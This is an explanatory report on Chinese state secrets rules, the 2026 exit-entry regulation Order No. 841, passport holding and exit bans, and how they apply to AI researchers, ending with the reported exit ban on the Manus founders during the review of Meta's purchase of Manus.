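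Under the State Council's 2024 implementing regulations for the State Secrets Law, an organisation that handles state secrets and isn't sure whether something new qualifies must protect it provisionally and refer it to the secrecy authorities within ten working days. The authorities then have ten working days to decide. In 2025 The Information wrote that DeepSeek's knowledge "could constitute" state secrets. If the company was using this procedure, that uncertainty should have lasted about a month.

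The second classification depends on a person's post. Article 43 defines secrecy-bearing staff as people who work in secrecy-bearing posts, and sorts them into core, important and general grades by their exposure to secrets. They are vetted and trained, and they sign an undertaking. Private companies can have such posts because Article 41 allows companies to do work involving state secrets. Some kinds of work, such as weapons research, also require a special qualification. The AI chip executive who spoke to 星島日報 held a secrecy-bearing post.

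Under the implementing regulations, the employer's personnel department and secrecy office give an opinion on each trip, and whoever has authority over the person's personnel and foreign-affairs matters then decides. That authority is easy to identify at a ministry or a state university but much harder to identify at a startup. The traveller must receive security training before the trip and report promptly on what happened abroad. The Wall Street Journal's sources described similar requirements for executives.

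The limits continue after the person leaves the job. Article 46 imposes a cooling-off period during which former secrecy-bearing staff may not take a new job or go abroad in breach of the rules. Neither the law nor the implementing regulations fixes the length of this period, and the employer sets it for each person. The duty to keep the secrets continues after the period ends. Both the law and the regulations provide for compensation or other benefits when secrecy duties restrict the rights of staff.

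While the legislature was considering the revision, the South China Morning Post reported that foreign businesses were worried about it and that there were calls for a clearer definition of a state secret. The final text did little to address these concerns. Article 15 requires officials to publish the detailed scope of secret matters only "within the relevant scope", so an outsider may be unable to find out whether model training is on the list.

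### Order No. 841

On 31 July 2026 the government published Order No. 841, a regulation of 19 articles signed by Premier Li Qiang. The regulation aims to standardise border administration, protect travellers' rights and safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Much of it concerns foreigners, visa agents and Chinese tourists in dangerous places.

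Officials gave two reasons for tightening the rules on Chinese citizens' departures, in remarks that the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026) reposted. They said some people were leaving under false pretences and ending up in gambling or fraud operations, while others were leaving in breach of the rules and illegally transferring technology. They also said the 2012 law authorised the new grounds, which fits item 6 of Article 12.

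The exit bans are in Article 4. The following table sets out its three grounds, from the text that the State Council (2026) issued.

| Conduct | Who may impose the ban | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining travel documents by fraud, or crossing the border illegally, and receiving administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | State Council departments, or the government of the person's home province after verification | Six months to three years after return to China |
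| Violating export-control, technology-trade or other regulations in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | State Council departments, including the commerce ministry | None stated |

The technology ground applies only if a person has violated a rule and the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. It does not cover an engineer who knows a great deal but has broken no rule, or one whose breach of an export rule was trivial.

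Both conditions are loose, though. The violation can be of rules on export control and technology trade "or other regulations", an open-ended list, and the danger need only be possible. A department can also act before a court or regulator has established the violation. For document fraud, by contrast, Article 4 requires that the person has already received administrative detention.

Oddly, the missing time limit means that someone who breaks a technology-export rule at home could face a much longer exit ban than someone who endangers national security while abroad, whose ban is capped at three years under Article 4. (The second person may well face a criminal case too, and suspects can't leave either.) Authorities must still cancel a ban when the reason for it disappears. Since a past violation can't be undone, the banned person would have to argue that the danger has passed, perhaps because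 the technology is out of date, which in AI might happen within a year or two.

Article 6 of Order No. 841 requires the authority that imposes an exit ban to tell the traveller in writing about the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to challenge the decision. It must also tell the border police, which was all the 2012 law required. The text doesn't specify that the traveller must be told before the restriction takes effect, although Song and Guan wrote that this is required, so a traveller could conceivably learn of a ban at the airport.

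The authority can also skip the notice if giving it might affect national security, a criminal investigation or similar matters. This exception is wide in technology cases, because a ministry that has decided an engineer may endanger technological security can easily argue that an explanation would affect national security.

### How lawyers and others read the order

Song and Guan write that Order No. 841 creates no completely new exit-approval regime, and that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The text of Article 4 supports them, since working at DeepSeek isn't a violation. But their reading covers only the new order. The order left item 5 of Article 12 in place, and that item doesn't require a violation.

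In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》*, CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, read Article 4 much more broadly. It wrote that the article gives a clear legal basis for banning people from leaving if they may threaten national security, and not only if they have broken a particular export-control rule. This seems wrong for the technology ground, which expressly requires a violation, but it describes item 5 well, which had been in force for thirteen years.

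The difference may not matter much to companies. Another law firm, CMS, predicted in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) that Chinese companies would become more cautious about technology exports and that foreign partners would face longer transaction times. Even without an official order, managers who aren't sure what a rule covers will often keep staff from traveling abroad.

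The government has tried to calm such fears. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, posted that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. This is probably true for nearly everyone. *New rules to cut overseas travel risks* (Yang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, cites a police-university professor's figure of more than 697 million border crossings in 2025, and the authorities plainly don't intend to examine most of them for leaked technology.

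But even a sincere assurance could offer nothing to a few hundred AI researchers, because the agency that gave it doesn't decide on exit bans and its post can't bind the ministries that do. The same Associated Press report quoted the consultancy Trivium, which saw the rules as further evidence of "just how serious China is" about stopping transfers of key technology and know-how. CISTEC advised its readers to note the power to demand travellers' electronic data and the exception to the notice requirement. The critics' basic complaint is that the key terms, "may endanger" and "interests", are too vague for a traveller to work out in advance whether a trip is legitimate.

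### The supply-chain and outbound-investment rules

Two other State Council regulations from 2026 touch on the movement of people, though neither is mainly about it.

Order No. 834, on supply-chain security, took effect on 7 April. Article 12, as translated in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026), requires companies and research institutions to keep their core technologies, and related systems and data, "safe and controllable". A company could cite this to justify strict travel rules for its best engineers, but the article gives it no power over their passports. Article 16 lets departments restrict the entry and exit of people who don't carry out China's official countermeasures against foreign states or companies, so it is unlikely to apply to a researcher going to a conference.

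Order No. 837, on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July and is more relevant. Article 13 covers a familiar way around export controls, in which a company moves the people who know the technology instead of the technology itself. According to Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) of Han Kun, it bars investors from transferring export-prohibited technology by sending technicians abroad, organising staff to work there, or giving technical guidance or training across the border. It also covers transfers of export-restricted technology by the same means. They say AI companies in particular should be careful. Investors who break the rules can be fined up to 10% of the sum invested, and the executives responsible up to 100,000 yuan.

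*出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (Chen, Duan and Xie, 2026) connects this article to Order No. 841. If a Chinese AI company sends three engineers to a new subsidiary in Singapore to teach the local team a technique that the state has banned from export, that breaches Order No. 837. A ministry can then bar the engineers from leaving China after they return if it decides that they themselves broke the technology-trade rules and may have endangered technological security.

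The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia notes that Order No. 837 creates no new export-control approval regime and relies on existing statutes. *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, offers a more worrying assessment, that the order gives the state "tremendous power" over foreign investment of every kind, including by individuals. Both assessments can be right, because putting scattered duties into one text with penalties makes them easier to enforce.

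### Which law could support an approval list

No published rule expressly creates an approval list like the one Bloomberg's sources described, with people chosen by their importance to the country.

The 2026 regulations cannot have been the original basis for the limits. Bloomberg's later report said the limits on staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek began at the start of the year, and the earliest of the three orders took effect in April. Order No. 841 would be a poor fit anyway, since it sets penalties for violations.

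The State Secrets Law matches the form of the reported limits most closely. It provides for approval of each trip, official discretion to refuse, and a report afterward. But it covers people because their posts give them access to classified information, not because of their talent. For this law to support the list, someone must have classified part of the work at Alibaba and DeepSeek and designated the relevant jobs as secrecy-bearing posts. The people in those jobs would know, because they would have been vetted and signed an undertaking. A reporter could help establish the legal basis by asking a source whether this happened.

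Item 5 of Article 12, by contrast, can reach anyone, with or without access to secrets, but it provides for a ban and not for a system of permission. A ministry could argue that if it may forbid all of a person's trips, it may also take the milder step of imposing a ban and lifting it for each trip it approves. Nothing in the article rules this out. It would be harder to justify the required finding that the person "may endanger" national security or interests. Being important to the country doesn't make a researcher a danger to it, so the ministry would have to argue that what the researcher knows makes any foreign trip risky. If that reasoning works, it applies to every leading scientist in China for as long as their knowledge is current.

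Counter-espionage law also allows exit bans. CGTN's *China espionage law allows entry, exit restrictions* reported that rules under the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law let the state security ministry stop suspected spies from leaving. Under Article 33 of the law's 2023 revision, the ministry can bar a citizen from leaving for a certain period, even without suspicion of spying, if their departure might endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Each ban requires a judgment about a particular person.

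The remaining possibility is that the list has no specific legal basis and, like the earlier travel advice, depends on companies needing officials' goodwill. In that case, only a separate exit ban would stop an engineer at the border.

The State Secrets Law probably explains the limits on some staff, particularly those working on chips or government projects. For the rest, officials may be relying on an informal instruction backed by item 5, so that they rarely have to use the formal power.

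The reported rule for spouses and children has a weaker legal basis. Article 45 of the State Secrets Law covers secrecy-bearing staff and doesn't mention their relatives. To stop a family holiday under item 5, a ministry would have to decide that the spouse or child may endanger national security or interests. If the real aim is to keep the executive from defecting, the ban would restrict a relative because of a danger posed by the executive.

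### An engineer who has broken no rule

Suppose an engineer at a private laboratory in Hangzhou has been invited to present a paper at a conference in Singapore. The engineer has a valid passport, isn't involved in any court case and has never broken an export rule.

The employer can decide whether the engineer travels on company time, refuse to fund the trip, and review the slides. Chen, Duan and Xie recommend that companies check each technical trip in advance for controlled items, restricted technology and sensitive data. Song and Guan suggest written records and clear limits on what the traveller may discuss. If the engineer takes annual leave and goes without permission, the company may be able to discipline them, depending on the contract and the company's rules. It can't ask the border police to stop them, and it can't lawfully keep their passport against their will.

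At the airport, officers may question the engineer under Article 3 of Order No. 841. They can ask why the engineer is traveling and require documents and electronic data, which could include the invitation and perhaps files on a laptop. The engineer must cooperate and tell the truth. If the engineer says "tourism" to avoid a long conversation, the officers may refuse exit for that false statement alone. Article 2 allows officials to dissuade people from going to very dangerous places, but Singapore isn't one, and dissuasion doesn't prohibit travel.

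The conference itself carries some legal risk. Presenting a paper that the company has already published should be safe, but someone might ask an engineer over dinner how the team cleaned its training data. Song and Guan warn companies to consider whether a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. China's list of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques since 2020, among them personalised recommendation based on data analysis. An engineer who explains something on the list without a licence has broken a rule, and the commerce ministry could impose an open-ended exit ban when they get home.

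If the engineer holds a secrecy-bearing post, they must apply for approval before booking anything. The employer gives its opinion, and the authorities may refuse even if the engineer's record is clean. Travelling without approval would itself be a violation.

An engineer in an ordinary post has no such duty to apply, but can still face a ban if a central ministry decides under item 5 that their departure may endanger national security or interests. Since September 2026 the ministry has had to explain its decision in writing, unless it concludes that the explanation would affect national security. A clean record is a defence against the technology ground in Order No. 841, but not against item 5.

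Resigning would remove only some of the limits. The company's travel rules would stop applying, and the company would have to return any passport it held. A former secrecy-bearing engineer would still have to wait through the cooling-off period, and item 5 applies to any Chinese citizen, whoever employs them.

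## How passport holding and exit bans work in practice

Reporters have learned little about how DeepSeek or Alibaba handles an employee's request to travel. They know much more about how this works at Chinese schools, hospitals, banks and universities, many of which have held staff passports for years and put the rules in writing. Courts and police have also imposed exit bans on thousands of debtors, business people and government critics, some of whom have described what happened to them.

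### From the list to the returned passport

Since 2003, senior officials and people who handle state secrets have had to report foreign trips in advance. Border officials have a list of their names and can stop an unauthorised departure, according to Deccan Herald's *No passports, no study abroad*, a reprint of a New York Times article from August 2025.

Schools also keep lists. Radio Free Asia's *China slaps travel restrictions on teachers, banking sector staff* (2024) describes a notice telling one county's teachers to hand their passports to their school's party office, which would make a list for the education bureau's personnel department. Border police can't use such a list to stop someone at an airport unless they receive it, and it isn't clear how often they do.

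Song explains that certain public servants and state-company staff must include a "statement of opinion" from their employer when they apply for a passport. In practice, an employer that objects to the trip can block the passport.

The employer then collects the passport. In April 2023 Wuhan University's computer science department told its faculty to hand in any new passport within seven days of receiving it. Of the groups in these accounts, that faculty is probably the most similar to researchers at an AI laboratory. Mainland residents use a separate permit to visit Hong Kong and Macau, so some employers collect that as well. Teachers in Xiamen and Tai'an had to surrender both documents in 2018, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Curbs Teachers' Overseas Travel, Recalls Passports 'Nationwide'*.

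An employee who wants to travel has to ask for the passport back. A Wuhan resident with relatives in education told Radio Free Asia that a trip to Hong Kong needed approval from the school, then the district education bureau, then the city's. A bank employee in Guangdong said staff had to apply at least ten working days ahead, and that some cities allowed one trip a year and others two. A nurse in Zhejiang told the Times she would need four layers of approval.

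Several layers of review can block many trips even if no single reviewer is strict. If each of four reviewers approves 90% of the requests they see, only about 66% get through. Reviewers also have a reason to be strict, because a principal may be blamed if a teacher doesn't come back but risks little by refusing the trip. Dongshu Liu, who studies China's civil service at City University of Hong Kong, told the Times that many of the limits probably came from midlevel officials trying to avoid trouble, without a clear central order.

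A music teacher in Hebei province asked to go to Malaysia, where her sister was going to study, and her principal refused. The Zhejiang nurse had long dreamed of visiting Vietnam but had never applied. Even if refusal rates were published, they would not count people like her who never apply.

Employees approved to travel may have to promise not to endanger national security or criticise China while away. Inner Mongolia University of Technology told its staff not to give interviews or meet "outside parties" abroad without authorisation. According to Deccan Herald, failing to hand the passport back within a week of returning can lead to a five-year travel ban, and some cities make retirees wait two years to reclaim their passports.

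Enforcement varies even within one city. The Zhejiang nurse said that nurses at other hospitals nearby still had their passports. Many of the people the Times interviewed had been told the rules only verbally, so they had no document to show a lawyer or a reporter.

### Why people learn of an exit ban at the airport

Unlike passport holding, an exit ban doesn't require the person's passport or cooperation. The authority imposing the ban enters the person's name and details in the border police's database, and officers find the entry when the person presents a passport at departure.

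Many bodies can ask for such an entry, including courts, prosecutors, police and government ministries. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, the Spain-based human rights group Safeguard Defenders found at least 14 laws that allow exit bans. Song counts 178, probably by including regulations and local rules.

A 1987 government notice said officials should tell people about a ban as early as possible, rather than at the border. Song found that officials mostly ignored this. At Shanghai's Pudong airport alone, thousands of travellers learned of a ban just before boarding.

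Officials have obvious reasons to keep exit bans quiet. A debtor or suspect who hears about a ban early might leave before it takes effect or look for another way out. Telling people also creates work and invites complaints, and the ban works just as well in secret. The officer at the airport may not know the reason for the ban, since another body made the decision.

In March 2025, Li Wenzu, the wife of a human rights lawyer, tried to fly from Wuhan to Thailand with her 12-year-old son. The *Real-Name Report on Border Control Cases involving Citizens in China* (2025), by the Alliance for Citizens' Rights, describes how police took them to a small room and told her the "relevant competent authorities of the State Council" had decided she could not leave. This wording closely follows the national security ground in the 2012 exit law but names no ministry, so she still didn't know who had made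 the decision.

Some people learn of a ban earlier by accident. Ren Quanniu, a lawyer, discovered one in 2016 when officials rejected an application to visit Hong Kong and Macau. Zhang Yi, a dealer, asked the police when a ban would end, and they said the system showed February 2023. Zhang applied for a passport that month, but the police refused and said the ban was long-term.

A ban's expiry date may be a poor guide to when it will end. According to Song, courts usually impose a ban for three months at first and can extend it repeatedly, while police normally impose one for a year, or up to five years in exceptional cases. Beijing police told Liu Sixin, another lawyer on the Alliance's list, that the ban renewed automatically.

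The written notice that Order No. 841 now requires may change this, at least where officials don't use the national security exception. If officials start sending notices, the number of known bans will rise even if they impose no more bans than before. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), published the day after the order took effect, criticised the order for giving administrative authorities more room to bar people arbitrarily.

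### Where a person can object

The place to object depends on who made the decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | Where to object |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a public employee's trip | Principal, personnel office or education bureau | Usually superiors in the same system |
| Refusing to issue a passport | Exit-entry police | Administrative review or a court |
| Exit ban in a civil case | Court | The same court or a higher one |
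| Exit ban by a government agency | Police, ministry or other agency | Administrative review or a court |

These routes often fail because the office that turns the person away is only applying someone else's decision. Song describes how Shanghai's exit-entry police refused Zhao Qinjun a new passport. The city's police had put Zhao on an internal list as a suspect in a contract fraud case. Zhao said nobody had brought a charge or given notice of the suspicion. The court ruled that the passport office had acted correctly and that another venue would have to decide whether Zhao belonged on the list.

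Someone who doesn't know which agency imposed an exit ban can't easily sue that agency. The lawyer Lin Qilei sought administrative review and filed a lawsuit after officers at Beijing's airport prevented a departure in 2015, and lost both.

In business cases, paying is often the quickest way to get an exit ban lifted. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Rise of Exit Bans and Hostage-Taking in China* explains that these bans typically end only after the foreigner meets the Chinese party's demands. According to Song, a Korean businessman in Tianjin got a court to lift his ban by paying the wages he owed his staff.

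### What researchers have counted

The main studies include no official total of exit bans. Safeguard Defenders estimated that "tens of thousands" of Chinese people are under a ban at any one time, according to a Reuters article in the Taipei Times (2023).

A figure in Song's article allows a rough check. Chinese courts placed exit restrictions on 34,000 debtors in the three years before March 2019, or about 11,300 a year. The number of people under a ban at once is roughly

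new bans per year × average length of a ban in years

About 2,800 debtors are under an exit ban at any time if the bans last three months on average, 11,300 if they last a year, and 34,000 if they last three years. Debtors alone would therefore account for the "tens of thousands" only if their bans last about two years or more on average. If the bans are shorter, police and ministries would have to be imposing many more, and Song gives no comparable figure for those.

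Reuters searched the Supreme Court's database and found eight times as many cases mentioning exit bans in 2022 as in 2016. Inquirer's *China's exit bans multiply as political control tightens under Xi* reports that most were civil cases. The increase probably reflects some real growth, but courts have changed how many judgments they post online, and a judgment can mention a ban that the judge refused to impose. There is also no judgment if a ministry bars a scientist who never sues, so the Reuters figures are much better evidence about debt collection than about national security.

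*Exit Ban Risk When Doing Business in China*, by California business professors Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen, identifies 128 cases of foreigners barred from leaving China between 1995 and 2019. Carr and Wroldsen found the cases through English and Chinese news articles and freedom-of-information requests to six governments (the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands). About a third arose from business disputes, though the real share may be higher because some governments supplied only totals.

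The 128 cases included 44 Canadians and 29 Americans, although the United States has about eight times as many people. Canadians may face more bans, perhaps because many have family in China, or Canada may keep better records. The American authorities say they don't know how many of their citizens are under a ban. Carr and Wroldsen think most cases go unreported because people fear that publicity would make things worse.

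Their study found that officials in the business cases generally seemed to follow the law and the application procedure. Most of the people they stopped were senior executives, but a few held junior posts.

The Alliance for Citizens' Rights, a group founded in 2025, names 63 people whose exit bans were still in force that December. Lawyers are the largest group, and nobody on the list is an engineer. The Alliance found its cases through public sources and personal contacts, so it was bound to find many activists and few people who avoid publicity. It also left out bans that officials had lifted. A ten-year ban was therefore much more likely to be listed than a three-month one, which makes bans look more permanent than they are.

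Human Rights Watch (2025) found that police in dozens of places now demand extra documents from passport applicants, such as bank statements and employment contracts. Officials say they are trying to prevent online fraud and illegal emigration. The evidence came from official complaints and from social media posts by residents, travel agents and employment agencies. The group confirmed the reports directly only with people from Fujian province. The limits appear to depend on where a person's household is registered, even if they moved to another province years ago, so an AI engineer registered in one of these places could have trouble getting a passport for reasons unrelated to AI.

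Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 23 Uyghurs outside China. The authorities had begun returning passports to some Uyghurs for foreign trips, but applicants had to state the purpose of their travel. The sample therefore has no direct testimony from people still waiting in Xinjiang.

Anecdotes can make exit bans seem more common than they are. A columnist in the South China Morning Post wrote that almost every executive they spoke to had a story about exit bans, but many of the stories were about friends, and several executives may have been describing the same case.

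### How undisclosed bans distort the numbers

A person under a secret ban usually enters a researcher's count only after trying to leave and then telling somebody. The number of known bans is therefore roughly

bans in force × share of those people who try to leave × share of those whose cases become public

The number of known exit bans can rise without any new bans if more people try to travel. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people are under secret bans, 20% of them try to leave in a given year, and 10% of those who are stopped make it public. Researchers would then learn of 20 cases. If 60% tried to leave the next year, researchers would learn of 60. Something like this may have happened when China reopened its borders in 2023, after three years in which few people could travel.

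About a third of the Alliance's 63 entries describe someone whom officers stopped at an airport or land crossing. Many of these people had a reason to try to leave, because they had relatives abroad or invitations to conferences. A DeepSeek researcher who follows official advice and stays in China could be under a ban for years without knowing it. The lack of public reports of exit bans on DeepSeek's engineers is therefore only weak evidence that none of them are banned.

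The same goes for growth over time. If a company starts holding passports, fewer of its staff will reach the airport and find out that they are under a secret exit ban.

### What carries over to private AI companies

Any company can collect its employees' passports, lock them in a safe and require a form before each trip. High-Flyer reportedly collected passports at DeepSeek. The practice of giving instructions orally also carries over easily to companies, as does the caution of managers who gain nothing by approving a trip.

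A private company lacks the other controls that state employers have over travel. A school's party office answers to an education bureau, and a ministry can send its officials' names to the border police. Some large private companies, including Alibaba, have Party committees, but these committees don't give personnel departments control over who gets a passport. An engineer at a private company can normally apply for an ordinary passport with an identity card and doesn't need the employer's consent.

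Officials can ask managers to collect passports, and can enter the most important researchers' names in the border database themselves. They would probably need the company's help to choose those names, since an official is unlikely to know which researchers can fix a failing training run. The company would then be acting for the authorities, even if its written travel policy never mentioned them.

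The public employees who spoke to the Times all said they wouldn't quit over their passports. The Zhejiang nurse earned about $27,000 a year, far more than her city's average, and thought the job was worth the restriction. Leading AI researchers may react differently, because they have other offers and could leave a laboratory that held passports, though a government list would probably still apply at their next Chinese employer.

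The reported limits on executives' families also have precedents. Eight of the Alliance's cases involve entire families. In February 2024 officials told the parents of Jiang Tianyong, a lawyer, that their leaving China might endanger national security. Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China's exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026) criticizes the same treatment of activists' relatives. Unlike these families, a chip executive's family presumably hasn't angered the state. Still, officials have clearly been willing to cite national security to restrict people who probably know no secrets.

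Founders can be barred from leaving China because of lawsuits involving their companies, a risk that ordinary engineers mostly don't face. In 2019 a Shanghai court imposed such a ban on Richard O'Halloran, an Irish director of an aircraft-leasing company, although he wasn't a party to the lawsuit. Song cites lawyers who had noticed that courts did this to people important enough to influence a case. An exit ban can therefore put pressure on a company as well as keep a person's knowledge in the country.

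### How the controls fail

Travel reporting depends on the traveler's honesty. An engineer can report a holiday in Thailand and leave out a dinner with a recruiter, and officials will find out only if they have another source.

Passport holding fails when the employee can get another passport. An employee might falsely tell the police that the first one was lost, which is risky but could work if the passport office doesn't have the employee's name on a list. Passport holding also fails when an employer returns a passport for one trip and forgets to collect it again.

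Pre-travel approval is weakest after a person has left China. An engineer with permission to visit Singapore can fly on to San Francisco and stay there. A five-year travel ban for returning a passport late won't deter someone who doesn't plan to return, so officials have to rely on the person's family, property and wish to come home.

Exit bans are harder to get around, but border officers can miss people. They had stopped Jiang Tianyong several times since 2010, but in May 2013 Jiang got through to Hong Kong by accident. After returning, Jiang was never able to leave again.

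People under a ban sometimes cross the border secretly. Safeguard Defenders described several "daring escapes" in the four months after its 2023 report. Lu Siwei, a lawyer, reached Laos that summer, but police there arrested him in July and sent him back to China in September. In April 2025 a Chinese court sentenced him to 11 months in prison for illegal border crossing, which normally carries a maximum of a year.

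All four forms of control also leave a gap, because researchers can share knowledge without travelling. A researcher in Hangzhou can explain a training method on a video call or to a foreign visitor. This transfers knowledge more slowly than working in the same laboratory for a year, and the call may leave a record that the police can find. But a government that mainly wants to prevent leaks would have to monitor conversations as well as travel.

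## The exit ban on the founders of Manus

News reports about exit controls in the Chinese AI industry rarely name the people affected. The main exceptions are Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the chief executive and chief scientist of Manus. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had barred both from leaving China while regulators reviewed the sale of their company to Meta. The sale and the government's decision on it are public, so readers can compare anonymous sources' claims about the founders with what happened to the company.

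### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Butterfly Effect, the startup behind Manus, opened in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a South China Morning Post article that ChinaTechNews reposted. In the spring of 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury began an investigation, according to *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), a column in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

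Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer, closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff there. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way around the American restrictions. If that's right, the founders left China at least partly because of those restrictions.

The Singapore company was older than the move. Its registration number starts with 2023, according to a legal analysis on the website of Chambers, which ranks law firms. Singapore's numbers for local companies begin with the year of registration. So the main change in 2025 was where people worked.

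On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was "joining Meta", for a reported price of just over $2 billion. Meta said the startup would shut down its operations in China, according to Fortune (2026). The sale closed within days. Manus was formally a Singaporean company, but the Chinese authorities said it still relied on Chinese talent and technology. On 8 January the commerce ministry announced an assessment of the purchase. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* lists this as the first official step in the case.

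### The summons to Beijing

In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, called Xiao and Ji to a meeting in Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times' story, notes that both were based in Singapore. Chinese border police could not have stopped them there. At the meeting, officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China.

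Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* reports that three people described the summons and two of them said officials had notified the founders of an exit ban. The evidence for the ban is therefore slightly weaker than the evidence for the summons, though most summaries attribute the whole account to all three people.

According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the founders could still travel within China, and Manus was looking for lawyers and consultants to help resolve the matter. Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law.

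The day after the story appeared, an AFP reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) records that the spokesperson, Lin Jian, said he was unaware of the matter. His answer neither confirmed nor denied the ban. The foreign ministry doesn't review investments, so Lin may not have known, but the answer is also a convenient way to avoid an awkward question.

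### The prohibition and the buyback

On 27 April the Commission announced that its office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to revoke it. The announcement, as carried in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is a single sentence that doesn't mention the founders or identify the security problem. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) said only that the deal had "apparently" raised concerns about the transfer of advanced technology.

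*The Manus Decision* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review system to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Kenneth Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) calls it "likely" the first publicly reported prohibition in China's AI sector since the review rules took effect in 2021.

Meta had owned Manus for four months by then and had already integrated its operations. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) compared undoing the deal to unscrambling eggs. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to phase the product out, while the founders sought $1 billion towards a buyback, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported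 that early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

Singapore did not contest the decision, even though Manus had moved there. In July a Singaporean minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China had not broken Singaporean law and that a technology company's home country decides whether it may leave, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Chee was talking about companies, and the article records no comment on the two founders.

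On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data created since the sale. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes the company's blog as saying it had to do this "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". The separation took effect on 1 September. Xiao, Ji and a third co-founder, Zhang Tao, stayed in charge, according to the company's statement in 凤凰网's *Manus宣布正式恢复独立运营，创始人肖弘及团队留任* (2026). Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that the earlier shareholders paid Meta $2 billion.

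### Where matters stand

In mid-August the Financial Times, again citing unnamed sources, reported that China planned to lift the travel ban. Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to now財經's summary of the report, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. The bans seem to have ended. On 8 October Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) cited someone familiar with the matter who said officials had lifted the limits on both founders. Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore and was in Singapore on 28 September, when Manus released version 2.0 of its agent.

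The evidence that Xiao is free to travel is better than the evidence for Ji, because the newspaper described trips by Xiao but had only its source's word about Ji. The newspaper's December column repeats that both are free to travel, but it refers back to the October article and so adds no new evidence. If the August report was right that the ban was still in force, Xiao was unable to leave China for between just under five and almost seven months.

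AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported that Manus raised more than $500 million in an October funding round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The round valued Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. Manus still runs its overseas business from Singapore, where it has more than a hundred employees. But all 17 jobs it advertised on the day of the funding announcement were in Beijing, and its owners are now mostly Chinese.

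The following table separates the public record from the anonymous accounts.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| China prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it | The Commission, in a public announcement |
| Manus is independent and its founders run it | Manus, in public statements |
| The purchase was legal | Meta, in a public statement |
| Officials questioned Xiao and Ji in Beijing | Three unnamed people, through the Financial Times |
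| Officials told them they could not leave | Two of those three people |
| Officials have lifted both bans | An unnamed source, through Lianhe Zaobao |

No Chinese authority has publicly confirmed the exit bans in any of this coverage. Manus's public statements in August and September and the social media posts by Xiao that Lianhe Zaobao quoted don't mention them. Still, the bans are probably real. Two newsrooms in different countries heard about them from people close to the case. Xiao was also reportedly back in Singapore about six weeks after the Financial Times said a return was coming, which would have been unlikely if someone had invented the ban in March.

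### Explanations for the bans

The bans may have been routine. Fortune noted that the Chinese authorities regularly stop people from leaving when they may be subject to an investigation. The reported events fit that practice, since officials asked the founders about possible violations, told them to stay while the review continued, and let them move freely within the country. Because the two founders lived abroad, investigators would have had an ordinary reason to want them nearby for a second interview.

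Although the ban was routine in practice, its legal basis wasn't simple. Chinese law bars criminal suspects from leaving, but nobody reported a criminal case against Xiao or Ji. The 2021 rules on investment reviews don't mention exit bans, and Order No. 841, which allows them for technology-trade violations, took effect only in September. The best fit is the national security ground in the 2012 exit law, which the Commission can use because it is a central ministry.

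The dates also fit poorly with the routine explanation. The review's decision came on 27 April. If officials had needed the founders only to answer questions, they could have let them leave the country in May. But the bans apparently lasted until at least mid-August, when the separation from Meta was nearly complete.

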